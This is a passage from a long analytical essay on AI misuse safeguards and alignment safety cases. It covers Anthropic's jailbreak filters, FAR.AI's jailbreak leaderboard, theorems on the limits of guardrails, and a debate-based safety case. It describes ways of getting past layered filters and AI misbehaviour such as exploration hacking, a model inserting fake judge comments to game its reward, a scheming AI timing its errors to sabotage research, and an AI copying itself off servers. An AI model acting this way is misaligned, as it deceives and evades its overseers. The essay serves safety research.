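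Anthropic's standard is also weaker than the system reading, under which no attack in the threat model may cause the harm. Anthropic decided that its policy required "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, not safeguards that were 100% effective. That is a reasonable aim for a company that can't prove its filters correct. But a significant obstacle may still not be enough, so the standard means little without some estimate of how often attackers will get past the filters.

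The quoted wording comes from version 2.2 of the policy. Anthropic revised the policy in 2026, but its approach to these safeguards seems to have changed little. An Anthropic risk report from early that year covers the same filters, monitoring, bounties and rapid repair, and still treats publicly known universal jailbreaks separately from the other threats.

### What filters, monitoring and repair contribute

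The filters are language models that check questions and answers as they pass and can stop an answer midway. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Slower, more accurate classifiers examine conversations afterwards. They can't take back an answer, but they can reveal that somebody has found a jailbreak. Anthropic also pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires firms to look for them on forums and black markets.

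After Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations and trains the filter on them. Building the new filter takes 30 to 40 minutes and testing it takes another hour or two, though releasing it can take days. To test the method, Anthropic trained a filter on the earlier half of a collection of attacks and tried it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

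Let J mean that the attacker obtains a universal jailbreak and R that Anthropic repairs it too late. Vetted customers can use the model without the filters, so let E mean that he abuses such an exemption. Let W mean that he steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and Q that he learns enough from harmless-looking questions. Then

Harm = J·R + E + W + Q

Theft of the weights is a minimal cut set, meaning it is enough by itself to defeat the system, because a thief can run the model without filters. A jailbreak alone is not enough. The system therefore depends on customer vetting and weight security in a way that it does not depend on the filters. Anthropic considers E, W and Q unlikely.

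For the main route, Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or at most 6 to 12 days of a 60-day project. An attacker who had all his questions ready could ask dozens of them in an afternoon. The estimate is therefore reassuring only if he discovers his questions as he goes, when an experiment fails and he needs to know why. Anthropic thinks this is much more likely, but acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help.

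### How many answers does the attacker need?

AI safety researchers had argued about this assumption in late 2023, before any company had publicly tested such a system. One side wanted more research on adversarial robustness, because people could jailbreak the leading models and could probably fool any AI that monitored them too. The other side accepted that people could fool the monitors but doubted this mattered much for biological weapons. If an attacker needs 100 answers and the monitor has only a 5% chance of flagging each dangerous request, the chance of catching him before he finishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

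The same formula gives very different results for other numbers of answers.

| Answers the attacker needs | Chance of catching him if the monitor flags 5% of requests | Share it must flag to catch him 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 30 | 79% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.5% |

If an attacker needs only one answer, the monitor has to be nearly perfect and act before the answer goes out. If the attacker needs 100, the monitor can miss 19 out of 20 requests and raise the alarm a day late, as long as someone then acts on it.

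The calculation treats each request as a separate chance to catch the attacker. If he has a trick that reliably gets past the monitor, he gets all 100 answers, and a monitor that catches 5% of requests on average may catch only 5% of attackers. The proposal therefore depended on keeping attackers from finding such a trick by trial and error. The company would check who its users were, ban anyone it caught, and give no sign before the ban that a monitor had flagged anything.

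This condition separates the two kinds of monitor in Anthropic's design. When a filter blocks an answer, the attacker learns that his attempt failed and can adjust it and try again, so the filter has to withstand his attempts for as long as he continues. A monitor that runs afterwards without alerting him gives him no feedback to adjust to, so it can be useful even if it is much weaker against a determined attacker.

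The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If each of 200 attackers has a 0.6% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70%. The proposed response was to monitor the number of open police investigations and, if there were more than three, pay for closer human review or shut the service down.

Computer crime needed a different calculation, because thousands of people already hack for a living and the danger is that AI makes their work cheaper. By the proposal's rough figures, a company might only need to keep the number of criminal requests below about 100,000 to hold the damage under $100 million. A monitor could miss thousands of these requests as long as the company could roughly estimate the total.

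The advocates of robustness replied that weak monitors cost money. Suppose a subscriber makes 300 requests a month and a person needs 15 seconds to check each. At $5 an hour, checking them all costs $6.25 out of a $20 subscription. If software can pick out the most suspicious 0.1%, the cost drops below a cent, but the less reliable the software is, the more requests people have to check. By the end, both sides thought that simple monitoring might work and that more robust monitors would make it cheaper. When an attack needs only one answer, though, robustness is necessary and not just a way to save money.

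### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a written list, or constitution, of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours (between about 3,200 and 7,400) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. At full detail, the best report answered five.

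The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. However, only the prototype had faced thousands of hours of attacks by human testers, so neither version had both that testing and a low refusal rate.

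One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The filter had correctly flagged the answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let it keep sending text for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the flag. As with the agents that each ran CaMeL, the system leaked even though the safeguard worked. Most of the best-scoring reports relied on weaknesses in the grading rather than in the filters.

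Another prototype did worse in a public challenge in early 2025. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past its filters on the first of eight questions, and four of them did so on all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Professionals can be faster. Around the launch of Claude Opus 4, FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak in a six-hour test.

339 people showed that these filters fail the standard that every safeguard must hold. Anthropic cares more about the four participants and the 33 hours. The participants also got feedback on their answers and could continue after the filters blocked them. A terrorist can't count on that, because he might lose his account or be reported. But he doesn't have to find the jailbreak himself if one of the four publishes it, so the fifty hours protect people only if the filters are repaired quickly.

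Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a sample of the requests from their first test.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Training to refuse | 14% |
| Refusal training and a filter on questions | 2% |
| Refusal training and filters on questions and answers | 0.5% |

The first row is low because attackers had often changed their questions so much that even an unguarded model gave nothing harmful. Of the attacks that got past the refusal training, the question filter missed about one in seven, and the answer filter missed about one in four of those. Neither filter is impressive alone, but together they missed one in 28 of the attacks that got past the refusal training.

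That multiplication depends on the attacker having to beat both filters at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each filter lets through one try in 1,000. An attacker who can't tell which filter stopped him may need a million tries, while one who can work on them separately needs about 2,000. In July 2025 FAR.AI reported that an attack designed to defeat layered filters one at a time succeeded in 71% of cases on a system where conventional attacks had never succeeded. Designers who rely on two weak filters therefore have to hide which one responded, and their safety argument has to assume that this stays secret.

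### The cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the filters. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| Version | Attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
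|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that judges each answer with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap filter, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| A probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the last version, testers found one serious breach, which took 30 hours to find and didn't work on all eight questions. The reduction in compute is the firmest result. The gain in robustness is less certain, because at the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in which model the filters guarded and, for some versions, in the questions and prizes. No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the third version,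 but outside experts found some using automated tools and a lot of effort.

A probe is a simple detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity instead of its text. It adds almost no computation, because the model has already produced that activity. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's errors overlapped less with a text filter's errors than two text filters' errors overlapped with each other. They also found that averaging a probe with a small filter stopped more attacks than averaging the two text filters.

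In the final version, the probe passes only the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to the text filter, so the text filter never examines an attack that fools the probe completely. Multiplying the stages' failure rates would therefore overestimate the protection. Because the filters depend on the probe, which uses the least compute, the designers compensate by having it flag traffic readily. A false alarm at that stage leads to a second look rather than a refusal.

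### The weakest model on the market

An attacker refused by one company can try another. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same tests on four leading models for FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 mostly public building blocks, and an experienced tester built 500 more. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and computer attacks.

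| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's own tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a terrorist would pay. The automatic grader missed about 24% of the successes that people recognized, so the counts for the two weak models are probably too low. A result of zero successes in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them could work. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers and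 are often the most powerful.

Even so, two models withstood every attack in the test, a better result than FAR.AI had guessed in 2023. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, was fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Timm and colleagues attribute the improvement to more than a year of work on layered defences.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that security depends on the weakest capable model an attacker can reach. In attack-tree terms, the models on the market are children of an OR node, so the price of dangerous help is the price of the cheapest option. If all four models could give equally good help, that price would be $58, no matter how much Anthropic and OpenAI spent. The component reading is therefore correct across companies, because every model has to resist misuse,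 but several imperfect layers may be enough within each company. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate, so the leaderboard doesn't establish how good the help would be.

Along with the results, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard. A developer meets it if no known or easily discovered example of the listed attack types can *reliably* get usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. The standard applies to the system's output, and the developer chooses the layers. FAR.AI picked attacks that other companies' products already withstand, so a model that fails is behind the state of the art. Even if a model passes, it may still be insecure.

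### A theorem about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that no fixed set of guardrails can be perfect. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. It assumes that the AI contains the information its developer wants to protect, that every guardrail is a computation, and that all the guardrails together can be treated as a single checker. The checker accepts a statement only if it is given a valid proof. In the main version, prompts can be any length, and infinitely many are forbidden, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden prompt.

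The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits."

1. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. Then a simple program could go through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepted a pair, and output that prompt.
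3. This program is short. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, it contains only the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. A million takes 20.
4. For large *n*, a program much shorter than *n* bits would then output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it, and proves a second version of this result for prompts of limited length. NIST announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

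The proof doesn't seem to establish NIST's conclusion. The truth that the checker can't verify is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing this. A finite filter can stop every adversarial prompt by refusing everything, or by accepting only a fixed list of harmless questions. The program in step 2 also has to recognize forbidden prompts to go through them, and a procedure that could do that would be a perfect filter. NIST's conclusion is believable for a reason separate from Gödel's argument. A useful filter has to let people ask ordinary questions in ordinary language, which offers endless ways to disguise a request. This is a good informal argument, and the record of jailbreaks supports it.

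Even if the theorem's conclusion is right, it gives no reason to prefer one reading to the other. If the threat model includes every possible prompt, no filter would meet the component reading. Vassilev's checker stands for all the guardrails at once, so no system would meet the system reading either. The theorem also doesn't rule out safety against a limited attacker, since a prompt that gets past the guardrails can exist without anyone being able to find it. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find one, and he recommends making new exploits require more resources than attackers have.

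### Filters weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, some language models can't be protected by any prompt filter that has much less computing power than the model. An attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that such a filter can't tell from harmless ones. They also identified a setting in which filtering the model's answers is computationally infeasible.

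Unlike Vassilev's prompts, these prompts are easy to find, so the result does apply to attackers with limited means. It counts directly against the component reading for any design that guards a large model with a small filter, as companies do to keep costs down. The filter could refuse every prompt it can't interpret, but it would then also refuse harmless prompts that look the same.

The theorem shows that such models exist, not that every model is one, and it concerns filters outside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that a developer can't secure an AI with external filters alone. A probe isn't external because it draws on the model's own processing, although nothing in the theorem guarantees that a probe will succeed. Monitoring after the fact also avoids part of the difficulty, since a company can use far more computing on a few suspicious conversations than on all its traffic.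 A company can also still ban a user or leave dangerous material out of the training data. A system with these other kinds of safeguard can still be safe against a limited attacker, but its designers can't make it safe just by adding more prompt filters that use little computing.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming email. Whether an output is harmful depends on its context, which the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the sender is advertising a product or stealing passwords, because the dangerous part may be a link that somebody adds later. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer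 that nobody can misuse.

The strongest reply is that weapons are unlike phishing. Email providers examine every message, but nobody similarly checks what a terrorist does in his own laboratory. Detailed help with making a weapon is dangerous in nearly anyone's hands, and the few people with a legitimate need for it can apply for an exemption. The AI company may also be the only party that sees the whole project, through questions asked over several weeks. If it does nothing, preventing an attack depends entirely on later defences such as controls on materials.

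This reply justifies putting safeguards at the AI company, but it doesn't make safety a property of the model. Sharma and colleagues tested the same model with and without filters, and the filters cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. The exemptions, the bounties and the repair team aren't in the model either. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its policy that safeguards may be unable to pass the required tests if a developer releases a model's weights or lets untrusted users retrain it without supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that safety isn't a property of the model, but it doesn't follow that defences against weapons misuse belong mostly downstream, because much of the context they say the model lacks is available to the company that runs it.

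## A safety case built on debate: listing the claims that must hold

Anthropic defends its filters by listing the routes to harm and explaining why each is unlikely. This resembles what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that British nuclear engineers adopted the practice in 1965. A safety case has to state everything that must be true for the system to be safe, so it shows which parts the system's safety depends on.

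*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to advanced AI. Developers first specify what they want to deploy and which outcomes would be unacceptable. They then divide the deployment into subsystems, such as an AI agent together with the classifier that monitors it, and estimate the chance that each subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome by itself. Finally, they look for ways several subsystems could combine to cause such an outcome.

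An invented example shows why they need both estimates. Suppose an AI that tries to copy itself off the company's servers has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 49% chance of getting caught, and a 50% chance of failing unnoticed. If the company shuts everything down the first time it catches an attempt, the chance that one succeeds before then is at most 1/(1 + 49), or 2%, however often the AIs try. But if 100 of them try at the same moment, the company has no time to react, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Even the 2% may be too low, because an AI could learn from failures that nobody noticed.

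Clymer and colleagues explain the possible arguments that an AI is safe using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or if a credible head of security says it is safe (deference). The cases for the helicopter and the email agent were control arguments. Yudkowsky wants a trustworthiness argument, which is harder to make because it has to establish how an AI will behave when it could do harm.

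### A research agent trained by debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues' *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, is the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument. It describes what a developer would have to establish, often with techniques that don't exist yet. The system is an AI that works inside an AI company and is somewhat better than people at AI research. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, take out a paper and reset the datacentre. The main concern is that the AI will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

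The developers train the AI by debate to make it honest, which here means that it gives correct answers. Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on the sketch, proposed this method with Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018.

1. One copy of the AI, Alice, answers a question and supports the answer with several smaller claims.
2. Another copy, Bob, disputes them. In the version that Buhl and colleagues use, he states how probable each claim is.
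3. The two argue about one of the claims, which Alice breaks down further, until what remains is simple enough for a judge.
4. The judge decides that last point, and training rewards the debaters according to the result.

The judge is a model that imitates human judgement, since people couldn't decide so many debates themselves. A full examination of an answer would follow every argument and counterargument. If each claim rested on ten others and the argument went six levels deep, the judge would have a million final points to decide. A debate follows only one path through these arguments. If both debaters can foresee where each path leads, the result should indicate who would have won if every path had been examined, much as one game of Go between strong players gives some evidence of who is better.

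Earlier versions of debate had a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice might support a false answer with 100 claims, only one of which is wrong, chosen so that neither debater has the computing power to find the error. If Bob has to point to the error, he can't win. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the version in which he gives probabilities instead. Bob can give each claim a 99% chance of being true, and Alice can't show that he is wrong about any particular claim because she can't find the error either. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is then only 37%, so her argument no longer establishes the answer.

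Buhl and colleagues derive the AI's safety from four claims:

- Skill: training has taught the debaters to play about as well as they can.
- Honesty: debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Persistence: the error rate stays below a limit, ε, after deployment.
- Tolerance: an AI with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

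### Skill: have the debaters held anything back?

For the skill claim, Buhl and colleagues want a proof that good debaters can exist with a realistic amount of computation, and training records showing that the debaters have stopped improving. But debaters can also stop improving because of exploration hacking, in which an AI avoids trying a strategy that training would reward, so training can't reinforce it. For instance, both copies might avoid a counterargument that they don't want people to learn about.

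The skill claim therefore has to hold even if the AI is trying to make it false, and ordinary training records can't show that. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's score hardly falls, Bob probably wasn't holding back a better strategy, but if he was, he might keep doing so during the test. Buhl and colleagues expect that researchers will have to examine the model's internals, and they call the lack of a reliable method for doing this a major gap.

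If this claim alone is false, debate rewards honesty but the AI hasn't learned to play it properly. The limit on errors then doesn't apply, because it covers only debaters who play near their best. More debate training after deployment wouldn't necessarily help, since the AI could hold back during that training too.

### Honesty: can the judge be fooled?

The honesty claim needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full examination, and reasons to believe that the full examination finds the truth. The full examination might not find the truth if Alice uses a word in different senses in different branches of her argument, because a judge who sees only the final points wouldn't notice. The version of debate in the sketch doesn't prevent this.

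The judge can also make mistakes. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones have to stay small under optimization pressure, just as a reward model's must. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring the systematic mistakes in trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but people may have different biases on questions whose answers nobody can check.

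If only the honesty claim is false, the debaters play very well and win by misleading the judge. Fixing exploration hacking could then do harm, because it would help them find better ways to mislead.

Debate training has begun to produce evidence on this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When Alice argued alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and did so in about 90% of her answers by 30% of the way through training. With Bob criticizing her solutions, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. It also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers couldn't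 see the peak on questions without known answers and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

These gains depended on limiting Bob's criticisms to 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. The word limit also keeps Bob from explaining subtle errors.

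In another run, the researchers weakened the judge and instructed both debaters to mislead it. Alice learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Bob kept inventing errors, and the judge often accepted them. The training as a whole still succeeded, with Alice's peak accuracy about the same as without the instruction. All of these experiments used mathematics, where a false argument is probably easier to expose than in open-ended research.

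*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a narrower requirement of the sketch, whether a critic helps a weaker model to judge answers to coding and logic problems. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, where the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge summarized the critic's statements instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result makes sense because a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add.

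Debate helps people too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one statement didn't help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a gain of 6.9% on claims about COVID-19. But judges who are right 57.6% of the time would still reward the wrong side in 42% of debates, and those errors average out only if they aren't systematic.

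The sketch uses a model as the judge, and the evidence about models as judges is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 experiments, models that imitated people with particular beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. This gap suggests that the models weren't imitating human judgement very closely.

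Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for systematic errors directly. They had 369 people read debates about detective stories, and one side sometimes used jargon, extra length, fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the tricks had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. This selection applied mild optimization pressure, and training against a judge for millions of debates would apply far more.

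### Persistence and tolerance: low stakes and high stakes

An AI that seemed honest in training may have been pretending, or it may stop being honest when it meets new kinds of question. Buhl and colleagues therefore have developers continue the training after deployment. Developers use debate to evaluate every answer and action, and they retrain the AI at short intervals, so it is under the same pressure to be honest as before. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that this process covers everything and runs often enough. If only the persistence claim is false, the AI starts out honest, but its error rate later rises above the figure the tolerance claim relies on.

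This only works if mistakes made before the next retraining do little damage. Christiano's *low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a setting as low-stakes if no single decision or handful of decisions matters much, so people care only about the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than retraining takes. A setting is high-stakes if one or a few decisions can do irreversible harm.

Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining catches up, and *T* the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned AI, within a constant multiple of

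ρ · *k* · √*T*

Suppose that the constant is 1, ρ is $100 and *k* is 10. Over 10,000 decisions, the limit is $100,000, or $10 per decision. Over a million, it is $1 million, or $1 per decision. The limit per decision falls because the AI keeps learning from the cases that arise, without anyone having to foresee the difficult ones. But if one decision can cost $1 billion, the limit over a million decisions is $10 trillion, which is too high to be reassuring. Christiano can't prove that neural networks achieve this limit, but he expects them to come close.

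The formula assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision is. Debate doesn't provide one, so Buhl and colleagues add a term, ρ · ε′ · *T*, where ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. If ε′ is 1 in 1,000, the term adds 10 cents per decision, and more training of the same kind doesn't reduce that amount.

Kenton and colleagues found that training against a weak judge eventually made the AI less accurate, and that debate closed less than half of the gap in peak accuracy. A reader of Christiano's essay argued that researchers have mostly solved the low-stakes problem, but these results suggest they haven't for work that nobody can check directly.

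For the tolerance claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is the worst one the AI could make, because they can't tell where the judge goes wrong. They then argue that sabotage would take many bad actions. The AI would have to produce a false paper that survives repeated debates, without doing anything along the way that debate would catch.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a run consists of 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1 in 1,000, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors occur at random, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 9 million. But a scheming AI could choose when to err, for example by making ten errors in one run out of every ten and none in the others. Its error rate would still be 1 in 1,000, but its chance of sabotaging any given run would be 10%. Retraining wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the errors that remain are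 those that debate fails to catch. The argument therefore needs a limit on the errors in any single run, not just on their average rate.

Resetting the datacentre is supposed to keep the AI from spreading a plan over several runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the AI might interfere with the reset, or that continued training might enable it to do more damage with fewer actions. The AI could also mislead people over a long time with technically true statements. Christiano similarly warns that a low-stakes world can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand.

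If the tolerance claim alone is false, the AI is almost always honest, but the rare exception is enough to cause disaster. In a high-stakes setting, the tolerance claim is false and the persistence claim fails too, because retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the AI propose many actions and debating them before it carries one out. They say this might restore the persistence claim but would only partly restore the tolerance claim.

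### Which claims are load-bearing?

Let S, H, P and T now stand for the falsehood of the skill, honesty, persistence and tolerance claims. Then

The argument fails = S + H + P + T

The argument fails if any one of the four claims is false, so each claim's failure is a minimal cut set. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the argument has about a 66% chance of holding. Raising that to 99% would require each claim to have about a 99.75% chance of being true. If a claim is false, the AI might still be harmless, but the developers would no longer have a reason to expect that.

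At this level, the component reading and the system reading therefore agree. They differ inside the claims, where the design tolerates many failures.

| What may fail | Why the argument can survive | When it can't |
|---|---|---|
| One debater lies | The other gains by exposing the lie | Both avoid the argument that would expose it |
| The judge makes mistakes | Random mistakes average out | The mistakes follow a pattern that debaters can learn |
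| Small changes in the probabilities would change the answer | The debate returns no answer | The setting makes a missing answer dangerous |
| Some deployed answers are wrong | Serious harm takes many bad actions | One bad action is enough |

Buhl and colleagues recommend combining the debate argument with separate arguments for safety. But a control argument for the same AI would probably also rely on the sealed datacentre, so both arguments could easily fail together.

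### Can a safety case give false confidence?

A safety case may omit a route to harm without its evaluators noticing. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made this criticism, and Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern after investigating the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan. To address this, Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that regulators can hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That is a reason for caution, but paying an opponent to find missing routes still seems better than relying on the developer to find them.

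Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. They complain that most AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests. This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to most safety cases, because its claims about skill and honesty are about training. Feakins and colleagues also oppose writing separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because the stages affect one another.

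Buhl and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, from the start of development. That is good practice, but a company that has already spent a fortune on a model has an obvious reason to write a bad safety case. Buhl and colleagues list the gaps in their own argument and conclude that it isn't strong with current techniques. But they had no product to release, so their candour is little evidence of what companies would write.

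### Irving's two worlds

A gap in the argument is more dangerous if something will look for it. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of a talk that Irving gave in October 2025, describes two worlds we might be in. In Adversaria, capable AI systems find and exploit any difference between what developers specified and what they meant. A single weak point can be fatal, and partial solutions are dangerous because they create false confidence. In Basinland, an AI that starts out close to good behaviour tends to move closer as training continues, so training corrects small errors and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one. Alignment is still hard in Basinland because it is hard to find a good starting point.

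Irving doesn't know which world we are in, and thinks the way people train and deploy AI may help determine this. The debate sketch is mostly suited to Adversaria, since it assumes that every error the judge misses is the worst possible. In Basinland, the remaining errors would be more scattered and mostly harmless, and the estimate of 1 in 9 million would be closer to the truth than 10%. Buhl and colleagues' hopes for high-stakes settings depend partly on something like Basinland. For example, they think it plausible that human judges are less likely to miss more serious errors.

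By June 2026 Irving had become chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit he helped found. According to 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, he thought AI companies' alignment plans might work but lacked compelling evidence, and he expected that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.
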